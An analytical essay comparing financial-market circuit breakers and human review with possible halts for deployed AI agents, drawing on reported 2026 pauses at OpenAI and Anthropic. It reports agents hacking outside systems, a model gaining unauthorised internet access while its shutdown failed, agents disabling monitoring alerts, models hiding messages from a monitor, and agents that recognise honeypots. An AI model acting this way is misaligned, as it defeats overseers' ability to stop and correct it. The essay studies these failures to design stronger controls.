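The simplest argument for replacing human review is speed. Trading now takes place in milliseconds and microseconds, and *Algo Bots and the Law* (2020) calls human reaction times "tortoise-like" by comparison. Hiring more reviewers would not solve this, because each would still need several seconds to review an order, and by then the price that made the order sensible may be gone. CME's pause in E-mini trading on 6 May 2010 started automatically and lasted only five seconds.

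In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the risks of machines much smarter than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a broader lesson from that pause. He argued that automation contributed to the crash but also helped to end it, because CME had correctly expected that prices could collapse too fast for people to respond. He took this as a reason to prefer "pre-installed and automatically executing safety functionality" to human supervision of a running system. The argument holds even if the pause did not cause the rebound, because it depends only on the weaker claim that no person could have stepped in so quickly.

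Bostrom called the episode a digression. The programs involved were not particularly intelligent, and he considered the threat from superintelligent machines fundamentally different. The fund's selling program did not search for ways around stop logic. The pause is therefore evidence about stopping fast, simple software, but it provides little evidence about stopping a system that might try to avoid the trigger.

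He also pointed out that simple programs can interact in ways nobody expects. Reviewing each action can miss these interactions even when there is plenty of time. The fund sold its 75,000 contracts in many smaller orders. A person checking them one by one would probably have approved nearly all of them, because each was an ordinary sale near the market price. The danger came from the total and from other programs' reactions to it.

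Someone who reviewed the original instruction would have had a better chance, since it told the program to sell regardless of price or time. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) questioned whether programs for large orders should ever be able to sell far below the market price "without a pause for human review". Such a review happens once and can take several minutes, so it does not need to be as fast as a halt.

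### What a halt misses

A halt reacts to a symptom, usually a price move. Suppose a fault in a broker's software overcharges every customer by $2 per trade. Share prices don't move, so the fault triggers no price band or halt, and after 500,000 trades the customers have lost $1 million.

Even losses as large as Knight Capital's in 2012 can fail to set off a price trigger if they are spread over enough stocks. The single-stock pauses then in force responded only to a sharp move in one share's price. According to the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee, they also applied only from 9:45 a.m. Knight's software had started making mistakes when the market opened at 9:30.

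A halt also does not undo earlier harm. For example, most of the badly priced trades of 6 May 2010 stood. Even when the halt and the cancellation rule both work as designed, some harm can happen before the halt and not qualify for cancellation.

A halt also doesn't remove the cause of a failure. Min and Borch, who study automated trading, note that smaller flash crashes have occurred since 2010, often enough to suggest that another is always possible. Someone still has to find out what went wrong, or the same programs may cause the same failure after trading resumes.

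### Comparing the costs

Whether a halt is good enough depends on how much harm gets through before it starts and how much of that harm is permanent. For a single fault, a rough estimate is:

loss with halts = harmful actions per second × seconds until the halt × loss per action × share nobody can reverse + cost of halts

One drawback of halts is that false alarms interrupt useful work. The main drawbacks of human review are that it takes reviewers' time and delays every action, including the harmless ones.

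The table shows this calculation for two invented systems, each with one serious fault a year. The first is a trading program, whose fault software can detect within seconds. The second is an agent that emails test results to a hospital's patients. It starts sending them to the wrong people, and the hospital finds out only when a patient calls five hours later.

| | Trading program | Hospital agent |
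|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions per second | 50 | 0.02 |
| Seconds until the halt | 20 | 18,000 |
| Loss per action | $200 | $2,000 |
| Share nobody can reverse | 90% | 100% |
| Loss from the fault | $180,000 | $720,000 |
| Cost of halts, at $5,000 each | $50,000 (10 halts) | $10,000 (2 halts) |
| **Total with halts** | **$230,000** | **$730,000** |
| Actions to review each year | 2,000,000 | 144,000 |
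| Reviewers' time, at $60 an hour | $333,000 (10 seconds each) | $72,000 (30 seconds each) |
| Cost of delay | $1,000,000 (50 cents each) | $36,000 (25 cents each) |
| **Total with review** | **$1,333,000** | **$108,000** |

For the trading program, halts cost about a sixth as much as review. They would still cost less if the reviewers were free, because the delay from review alone costs more than the halts and the fault together. For the hospital, review costs about a seventh as much as halts, even though the hospital's agent makes mistakes far more slowly than the trading program.

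Both answers depend heavily on how soon the halt happens. The trading fault costs $9,000 a second, so halts lose their advantage if detection takes longer than about 140 seconds. If the fault ran for 45 minutes, as Knight's did, it would cost $24.3 million. The hospital could do without reviewers if it could detect the wrong addresses within about 40 minutes.

A more sensitive trigger can also cost more than it saves. Halting after 10 seconds instead of 20 would save the trading firm $90,000 on the fault. But if the lower threshold raised the number of halts from 10 to 30 a year, the extra halts would cost $100,000.

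The table also assumes that reviewers catch every mistake, but someone who has approved hundreds of correct emails in a row may stop reading them closely. In the hospital example, review would still be cheaper even if reviewers missed four out of five wrong emails.

An average can be a poor guide when one action could be catastrophic. Defense One (2015) uses the term "human circuit breaker" for someone in the position of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 suspected that a warning of incoming American missiles was false and did not alert his superiors. Petrov had a few minutes to judge one warning, and a system that could stop a nuclear war after the first launch would not have helped him. Share trading differs in all three respects. The article also describes fatal human mistakes, such as the US warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner, so having a reviewer does not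 make such a system safe.

Software that compares each address with the patient's record before an email goes out would cost the hospital less than either halts or reviewers. US share markets use similar checks alongside halts. Rule 15c3-5, the SEC's 2010 rule on brokers' risk controls, requires automatic checks on each order before it reaches an exchange. It also banned naked access, in which a broker's customers sent orders to an exchange without passing through the broker's controls. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee supported the rule and wanted similar duties for firms that sponsor automated orders in futures. The record of US share markets since 2010 therefore cannot show how well halts and cancellations would work without a check on every order.

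### Where people remain

People in the market system have mostly stopped judging single orders, but they still make the decisions that affect all orders at once, such as where to set the thresholds. Past data cannot settle how much interruption a calmer market is worth. In 2011 the committee suggested a first market-wide halt as short as ten minutes, which could be triggered until 3:30 p.m. The exchanges chose 15 minutes and 3:25 p.m. After March 2020, the MWCB Working Group considered lowering the first trigger from 7 to 5 percent but decided against it because earlier triggers had been too low.

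During the halts of March 2020, the conference call stayed open until every stock was trading again. CME depended on the call, while everyone else used it to confirm the automatic messages they had already received.

People also decide when trading programs return to the market. On 6 May 2010, many high-speed programs shut down and stayed off until senior staff had reviewed the situation and reset them by hand. The committee therefore worried that CME's five-second pause, though long enough that day, might be too short after real bad news, when more programs might shut down until staff reset them. Stop logic could then pause the market repeatedly, with only the remaining programs able to respond in time. The committee recommended that the CFTC and the exchanges consider a second, longer pause for use when the first attracts no buyers.

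Restarting trading after a halt may depend on relatively few firms being willing to take part. In almost every group of securities that the MWCB Working Group examined, the five firms most active in January 2020 accounted for a larger share of trading in the reopening auctions than in the opening auctions. The figures don't show whether people or programs at those firms decided to trade.

After a halt, officials decide which trades to cancel, and some of these decisions take far more judgment than others. A US exchange now mostly applies a percentage threshold, whereas the London Metal Exchange's chief executive had to choose between four bad options within a few hours.

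People therefore decide how to design the controls, restart trading and repair errors, instead of reviewing each action. This saves a lot of work, but a mistake in one of these decisions can do more damage than a mistake about one order. When London Metal Exchange staff switched off the price bands for nickel, they removed that limit from every nickel trade. NYSE staff dismissed one failed check in January 2023, and thousands of securities missed their opening auctions the next morning.

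These jobs are also hard to practise. The computer scientist John Cartlidge observes that when a complex automated system fails, people still expect someone to step in, diagnose the problem and fix it. He applies the "ironies of automation", as engineers call them, to high-frequency trading. One is that automation takes over the routine work through which people used to learn the system, and leaves them with the rare emergencies, when they need that knowledge most. Cartlidge suggests borrowing from aviation, which has a much better safety record.

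### When a halt is enough

The cost estimate suggests what has to be true before an organisation can rely on halts and cancellations instead of reviewers.

The first requirement is a fast, public measure of failure. It has to be fast because harm accumulates until the halt begins. It should be public so that everyone stops on the same signal and outsiders can check afterwards whether the halt was justified. Share prices are unusually good for this, but the hospital had no comparable signal that its emails were going to the wrong people.

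A halt must also leave the system in a safe state. Most investors can wait 15 minutes to sell a share, although a firm with an unfinished hedge may lose money. A self-driving car cannot safely switch itself off in the fast lane, and a ventilator cannot pause at all while a patient depends on it. Engineers would first have to design a safe way to stop, such as having the car pull over.

Organisations have to limit the harm that occurs before a halt is triggered. They can do this by capping the size or number of actions, as CME did with its maximum order size, even if they cannot detect failures any faster. Making actions reversible also helps, because a refund or a cancelled trade reduces the loss that remains after the halt.

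These requirements can partly make up for each other because the factors in the estimate multiply. A slow halt may be acceptable if nearly everything the system does is reversible, and permanent effects may be acceptable if the system can do only a little harm per hour. But the harm from halting is added separately, so speed and reversibility can't make up for a stop that is dangerous.

Finally, someone must have authority over all trading venues or, for an AI system, over every copy and route through which the harmful activity could continue. If a halt covers only 60 percent of the activity, the other 40 percent continues to cause harm, and some of the halted activity may move to where the halt doesn't apply. NYSE's slow mode had this weakness in 2010.

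### No referee in war

Paul Scharre, a former soldier and now executive vice president of CNAS, a US national security think tank, uses stock markets to show how much depends on that authority. In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he wrote that regulators had managed the risk of flash crashes with circuit breakers, but that "battlefields lack these fail-safes". He fears a "flash war", in which automated weapons react to each other and escalate a conflict before people can control it. He raised it again in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, asking how anyone would end a war "that's happening at superhuman speeds". His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, describes such a war as one in which people have no way "to call a timeout".

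A trading pause stops buyers and sellers together because every exchange has to obey it. No official can stop two opposing armies in the same way. Suppose two countries' drones patrol the same border and one fires by mistake. The other side's drones fire back, and within a minute hundreds are fighting. Either country could pause its own drones, but the first to do so may lose them.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a military version of the circuit breaker. Armed forces would automatically restrict what their AI systems may do once a conflict passes a preset level of intensity, to give commanders time to think. This could work for accidents inside one country's forces, and it might keep a small clash from growing if the other side also held back. But if a determined enemy learned the threshold, it could trigger the restriction on purpose and then attack. To prevent this,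 both sides would need matching limits and some way to check that the other was obeying them.

The crypto crash of October 2025 is a better test of the need for a single authority than war, which also fails most of the other conditions. In war, deaths are irreversible, the two sides have no shared measure of escalation, and an air defence system that stops during an attack is not safe. In the crypto crash, prices were public and the losses were in money, yet each exchange still had a reason to stay open while its competitors did. German share trading shows that a formal authority is not always necessary, since traders on smaller venues largely stopped by themselves to wait for the main exchange's auction, though enemies at war have nothing similar to wait for.

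Competition also makes human review harder to keep. Rodriguez cites Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who asked how to respond if rivals hand decisions to machines that decide faster but badly. A country that requires human approval for every shot could lose to one that doesn't. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), also by Scharre, denies that an AI arms race is under way but warns that countries that believe in one may cut corners on testing. That would weaken the design stage, where people have to exercise most of their judgment once nobody reviews each action.

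## What would a comparable halt for deployed AI systems require?

A market-wide halt has six parts: a measured quantity, a threshold, an authority that can order the stop, a stopped state, a restart rule and a regular test. As of early December 2026, AI agents appear to have no common halt of this kind. Developers can stop their own systems, and OpenAI did so twice in 2026. But it decided for itself when to stop and resume, and the pauses covered training and internal work rather than its customer products.

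### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, too late for a halt to prevent it, and announced this the next day. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week earlier, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

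On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks to secure its research systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) also describes a new monitoring rule. Software checks a model's activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot rule out a likely serious violation within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing when in doubt makes sense when a needless pause does far less harm than a missed attack.

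The arrangement failed on 20 September, when a model in training gained internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the August rule covered this run, staff should have stopped it about two hours earlier.

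OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and the use of tools by its most capable models. It announced the pause on 25 September and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce the restart until 23 October (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length as 11 days, which would put its start on the day of the incident, but Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates the decision to 25 September. Outsiders learned of the restart 22 days late, whereas share traders learn of a halt or restart almost immediately because they have to act on it.

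OpenAI's eleven-day pause was about 190,000 times as long as CME's five-second pause in 2010, but OpenAI had to find and repair faults. CME's computer was working, and its pause only had to give buyers time to appear. The delay before each stop is a fairer comparison. CME's computer stopped trading before the dangerous orders could execute, whereas OpenAI's training run continued for hours after software had flagged it.

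The table compares OpenAI's September pause with the US market-wide halt.

| Part | US market-wide halt | OpenAI's September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | The S&P 500, published every second | OpenAI's private monitoring of its models |
| Threshold | Falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent | OpenAI's judgment after an incident |
| Authority | The exchanges, under rules the SEC approved | OpenAI |
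| Stopped state | No trades, but traders can withdraw orders | No training, evaluation or tool use by the most capable models |
| Restart rule | Auctions after 15 minutes, except after a 20 percent fall | When OpenAI is confident in its safeguards |
| Test | Four tests of the halt messages a year | Security tests before the restart |

The September pause is also weak evidence about halting a deployed product. OpenAI said the restart covered training and "internal inference", meaning its own use of the models, which suggests that customers kept their service throughout.

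### What would a halt measure?

Some activity by AI agents involves prices, which could trigger a halt as a fall in the S&P 500 does for shares. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) describes how two sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other in 2011 until they had raised the price of a biology textbook on Amazon to about $24 million. A price band would have stopped the increases early.

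Most of what agents do has no price. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests other signals to monitor in a controlled market where agents deal with each other, but does not set thresholds for them. Software would check for a rapid increase in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking over an unusual share of a resource, and a jump in the number of new tools that agents create.

These measures detect unusual activity, which may or may not be harmful. Suppose shopping agents normally make 1,000 purchases a minute, and a halt begins at 3,000. A holiday sale could push the count to 3,500 and stop every agent, although nothing is wrong. But an agent that copies one hospital's medical records would hardly change the count, so it probably wouldn't cause a halt.

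OpenAI's monitoring can catch a single serious violation because it examines what a model is doing, but it adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. It is also private, so nobody outside the company can check whether OpenAI should have stopped sooner.

A developer also sees only its own part of the activity. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that when many people and organisations run agents, perhaps nobody can see the whole system. Suppose 500 companies' purchasing agents read the same false report of a shortage and each doubles its order for a part. Each company sees only its own larger order, but together the orders use up the supplier's stock and cause a real shortage.

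Share markets solve this problem with the consolidated feed. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) proposes a similar system for finance, in which companies would collect data from their AI systems and regulators would run agents that look for dangerous patterns across the sector. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests measuring how closely agents' actions match, such as when they switch marketplaces at the same time, and using that measure to trigger pauses or speed limits. Both ideas depend on operators sending data in a common format. This is easier for financial firms, which already keep detailed records of trades, than for operators of agents that write emails or change code.

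Even with a common feed, someone would have to choose the thresholds. US exchanges had decades of share prices and still revised their triggers several times. The comparable record for AI has only begun. On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour, along with six reports (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

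Reports like these can show which warning signs came before real harm. The number of reports would make a poor trigger, though, because a developer that searches harder will find more incidents and could face a halt for being thorough.

### Who could order the stop?

During a halt, an exchange stops executing orders without switching off traders' programs, so the halt works the same way whether a person, a simple program or an AI agent sent the order. For AI trading on exchanges, the existing halts may therefore need only adjustment. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2024) recommends designing or modifying circuit breakers and margin requirements for flash crashes that AI might cause, but leaves the specific values to regulators.

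In the full chapter behind that summary, published in *Advances in Artificial Intelligence*, Abbas, Conde Vitureira and colleagues (2024) also call for measures to keep over-the-counter markets resilient as AI spreads. Those markets have no central exchange that could stop all trading, and most work by AI agents similarly has no central point from which it could all be stopped. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that once agents from several organisations share an environment, no single organisation can reach the whole system.

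The developer of the underlying model comes closest to having an exchange's power to halt trading. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) warns that many agents may depend on the same few models and cloud services, so a fault in one can spread widely. The same dependence would let a developer stop many agents by cutting off access to its model. Hammond and colleagues suggest using a wider variety of models to prevent shared faults. That would make failures smaller, but a halt would then need the cooperation of more companies.

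A developer that stops its customers' agents loses revenue and may lose the customers to competitors. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), an essay on whether the industry should regulate itself, raises a broader version of this concern. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic, whose chief executive Dario Amodei has called for a slower pace, was then ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public.

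Anthropic's own rules suggest that AI companies do face pressure to keep pauses short. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, but Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to competition and investors' demands. Anthropic can lengthen the wait later, and even 14 days is a restriction it did not have before.

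A shared trigger would reduce the disadvantage of stopping first, since competitors would have to stop too. So far each company has acted separately. Anthropic paused some training in the summer after its own agents took unauthorised action on the internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). A private agreement could create legal trouble. According to TechSpot, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down has helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Exchanges avoid this problem by coordinating their halts under plans that the SEC approves.

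A law could give a government agency similar authority over AI developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines one for the United States. It would let regulators block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk was unacceptable. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds that a model could not pass without matching progress on safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that the essay proposes no specific values for these thresholds.

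Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Critics want stronger measures, and US Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), supports a permanent ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". Condon reports that President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

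This debate is mostly about how fast companies may develop new models. A regulator with the power to block a training run would still need a separate way to stop thousands of agents that customers are already using. National law would also apply only within one country. The US government has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Officials could use it to warn each other, but neither government could order a halt in the other country.

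### What should agents do when they stop?

A trading halt in a share leaves only unfilled orders, but an AI agent may be halfway through a task when it is halted. Suppose it has paid 120 of a company's 200 employees. If it stops instantly, 80 people go unpaid, and if it has not recorded the last payment, someone may be paid twice. A safer design would let the agent finish and record the current payment, then give a person the list of employees not yet paid.

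Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems that the law classes as high-risk so that the people in charge can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. The system must then halt in a safe state. The article applies to one system at a time, and it does not set a trigger or provide for a common stop across many operators. Each developer has to work out what a safe state is.

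Many users will also depend on the agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes a staged response. The mildest stage would raise the cost of transactions or limit how often particular agents can make requests, and the most severe would pause all "non-essential" activity. Deciding what counts as essential would be difficult, and every operator would have a reason to claim that its agents are. An agent that monitors patients should keep running and one that writes advertisements can wait, but an agent that orders supplies for both a hospital and a hotel is harder to classify.

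Slowing agents down in advance would avoid some of these problems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting action in a market. With a delay of 20 minutes, an alert as fast as the one on 20 September would arrive before the action took effect. Delays like this suit only tasks that can wait.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest partly separating agents' markets from the ordinary economy, perhaps by giving agents their own currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money only under certain rules. In a crisis, an authority might stop the currency exchange while agents kept trading with each other, so that losses spread more slowly. They acknowledge that a completely sealed market would be useless. The separation would do little about leaked files or damaged software, which do harm without any money changing hands.

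### When could they restart?

After a 15-minute market halt, the reopening auction shows whether buyers have returned, but AI agents have no equivalent. If an agent has been deleting the wrong files, waiting 15 minutes will not fix the fault, and the first sign that it remains may be another deletion. *Distributional AGI Safety* would therefore let agents resume only once someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. The proposal does not specify who would make that judgment.

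OpenAI decided for itself when to resume training its systems. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". During the pause, it had teams of agents test its defences, and it repaired the flaws they found. It also decided to stop training the model involved in the September incident and planned to start again with a new run. These were substantial steps, but OpenAI set the standard and judged whether it had met it.

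Outside evaluators could make such a decision more credible. On 22 October, three weeks into training, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this.

Anthropic's latest delay has a similar limitation. It has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and will wait longer if not satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei stressed that no incident caused the delay. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer thezvi calls even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate", so a restart that satisfies Anthropic would not satisfy him. A published list of tests would at least let both sides argue about the standard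 before the restart.

The restart needs a speed limit. In the shopping example, a one-hour halt leaves 60,000 purchases waiting. If the agents try to clear them in 20 minutes, they make 3,000 purchases a minute on top of the usual 1,000, which sets off the halt again. Spreading the backlog over an hour would keep the total at 2,000 a minute, safely below the trigger. In August 2015, reopening rules similarly caused repeated trading pauses in many ETFs.

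### How often would a halt need testing?

The failed shutdown of 20 September is a strong argument for regular drills. OpenAI's monitor worked and a person responded within minutes, but the shutdown did not happen. The Tribune reports that OpenAI improved its shutdown systems before resuming.

It takes many drills to show that a stop is reliable. A stop that fails 14 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of passing 20 drills in a row (0.86^20). To rule out a failure rate above 1 percent with the same confidence, a developer would need about 300 drills without a failure. This is feasible for software because the developer can stop a small group of agents every day without interrupting the rest. The developer should also sometimes stop all the agents at once, since a command that reaches 100 agents may not reach 100,000.

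In March 2020, exchanges also discovered that CME relied on a phone call to learn of a halt. A full test of an AI halt would have to include the companies that run the agents and the services the agents act on, because a developer testing alone cannot tell whether a customer has a backup model that takes over when the first one stops.

### Models that nobody can recall

A halt ordered through a developer will not reach copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Share trading has no exact equivalent of this problem, but exchanges show a way around it, because they can refuse orders from a trader's computer without controlling it.

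Tomašev and colleagues describe the tools that other services would need to do the same. Each agent would have a digital identifier and carry credentials, which are signed statements that a bank or shop can check. A regulator could revoke a dangerous agent's credentials, and the law might forbid transactions with unregistered agents. Anyone could still run a downloaded model, but services that follow the rules would no longer let it make payments or sign contracts.

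How well revoking an agent's credentials works depends on how hard it is to get a new identity. One proposed type of identifier requires no registration and suits agents that exist for a single task. An agent that had lost its credentials could return under a new name within seconds unless each identity led back to a person or company. Identifiers also don't stop an agent that breaks into a computer, because it doesn't ask for permission, so possible targets still need ordinary security.

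### Agents that interfere with the stop

Traders change their behaviour when they expect a halt, which is the idea behind the magnet effect, but they cannot disable the trigger on the exchange's computer. Some AI agents may be able to disable the trigger meant to stop them. In October OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened and turned off alerts in an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks (ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026)). The company had no satisfying explanation and was investigating whether its models tend to avoid monitoring more generally. Two cases cannot establish such a tendency, but they show that a monitor is unreliable if the agents it monitors can change it.

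Agents might also hide what they are doing from a working monitor. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one language model had to conceal a message in ordinary text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4, released in 2023, got its message through undetected 26 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the older GPT-3.5. The researchers had instructed the models to hide the messages, so the result doesn't show whether they would do so on their own. It still suggests that a halt should not depend only on reading what agents write to each other.

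The opposite danger is that an agent sets off a halt on purpose. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) warns that agents might deliberately destabilise a system if they could gain from it. If a common halt stopped every company's purchasing agents at 3,000 purchases a minute, a competitor could flood the market with small orders to stop its rivals at a busy time. Charging for each order would make this more expensive, and identifiers would help investigators find out who was responsible.

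Developers can test for interference by creating situations in which an agent appears to be unobserved and checking what it does. Hammond and colleagues recommend these tests, which they call honeypots, but a capable agent may recognise one and behave well only while it lasts. Separating the controls is more reliable. If the shutdown runs on systems that the agents cannot access, and banks and other services can independently refuse their requests, an agent would have to defeat several organisations' controls to keep operating.
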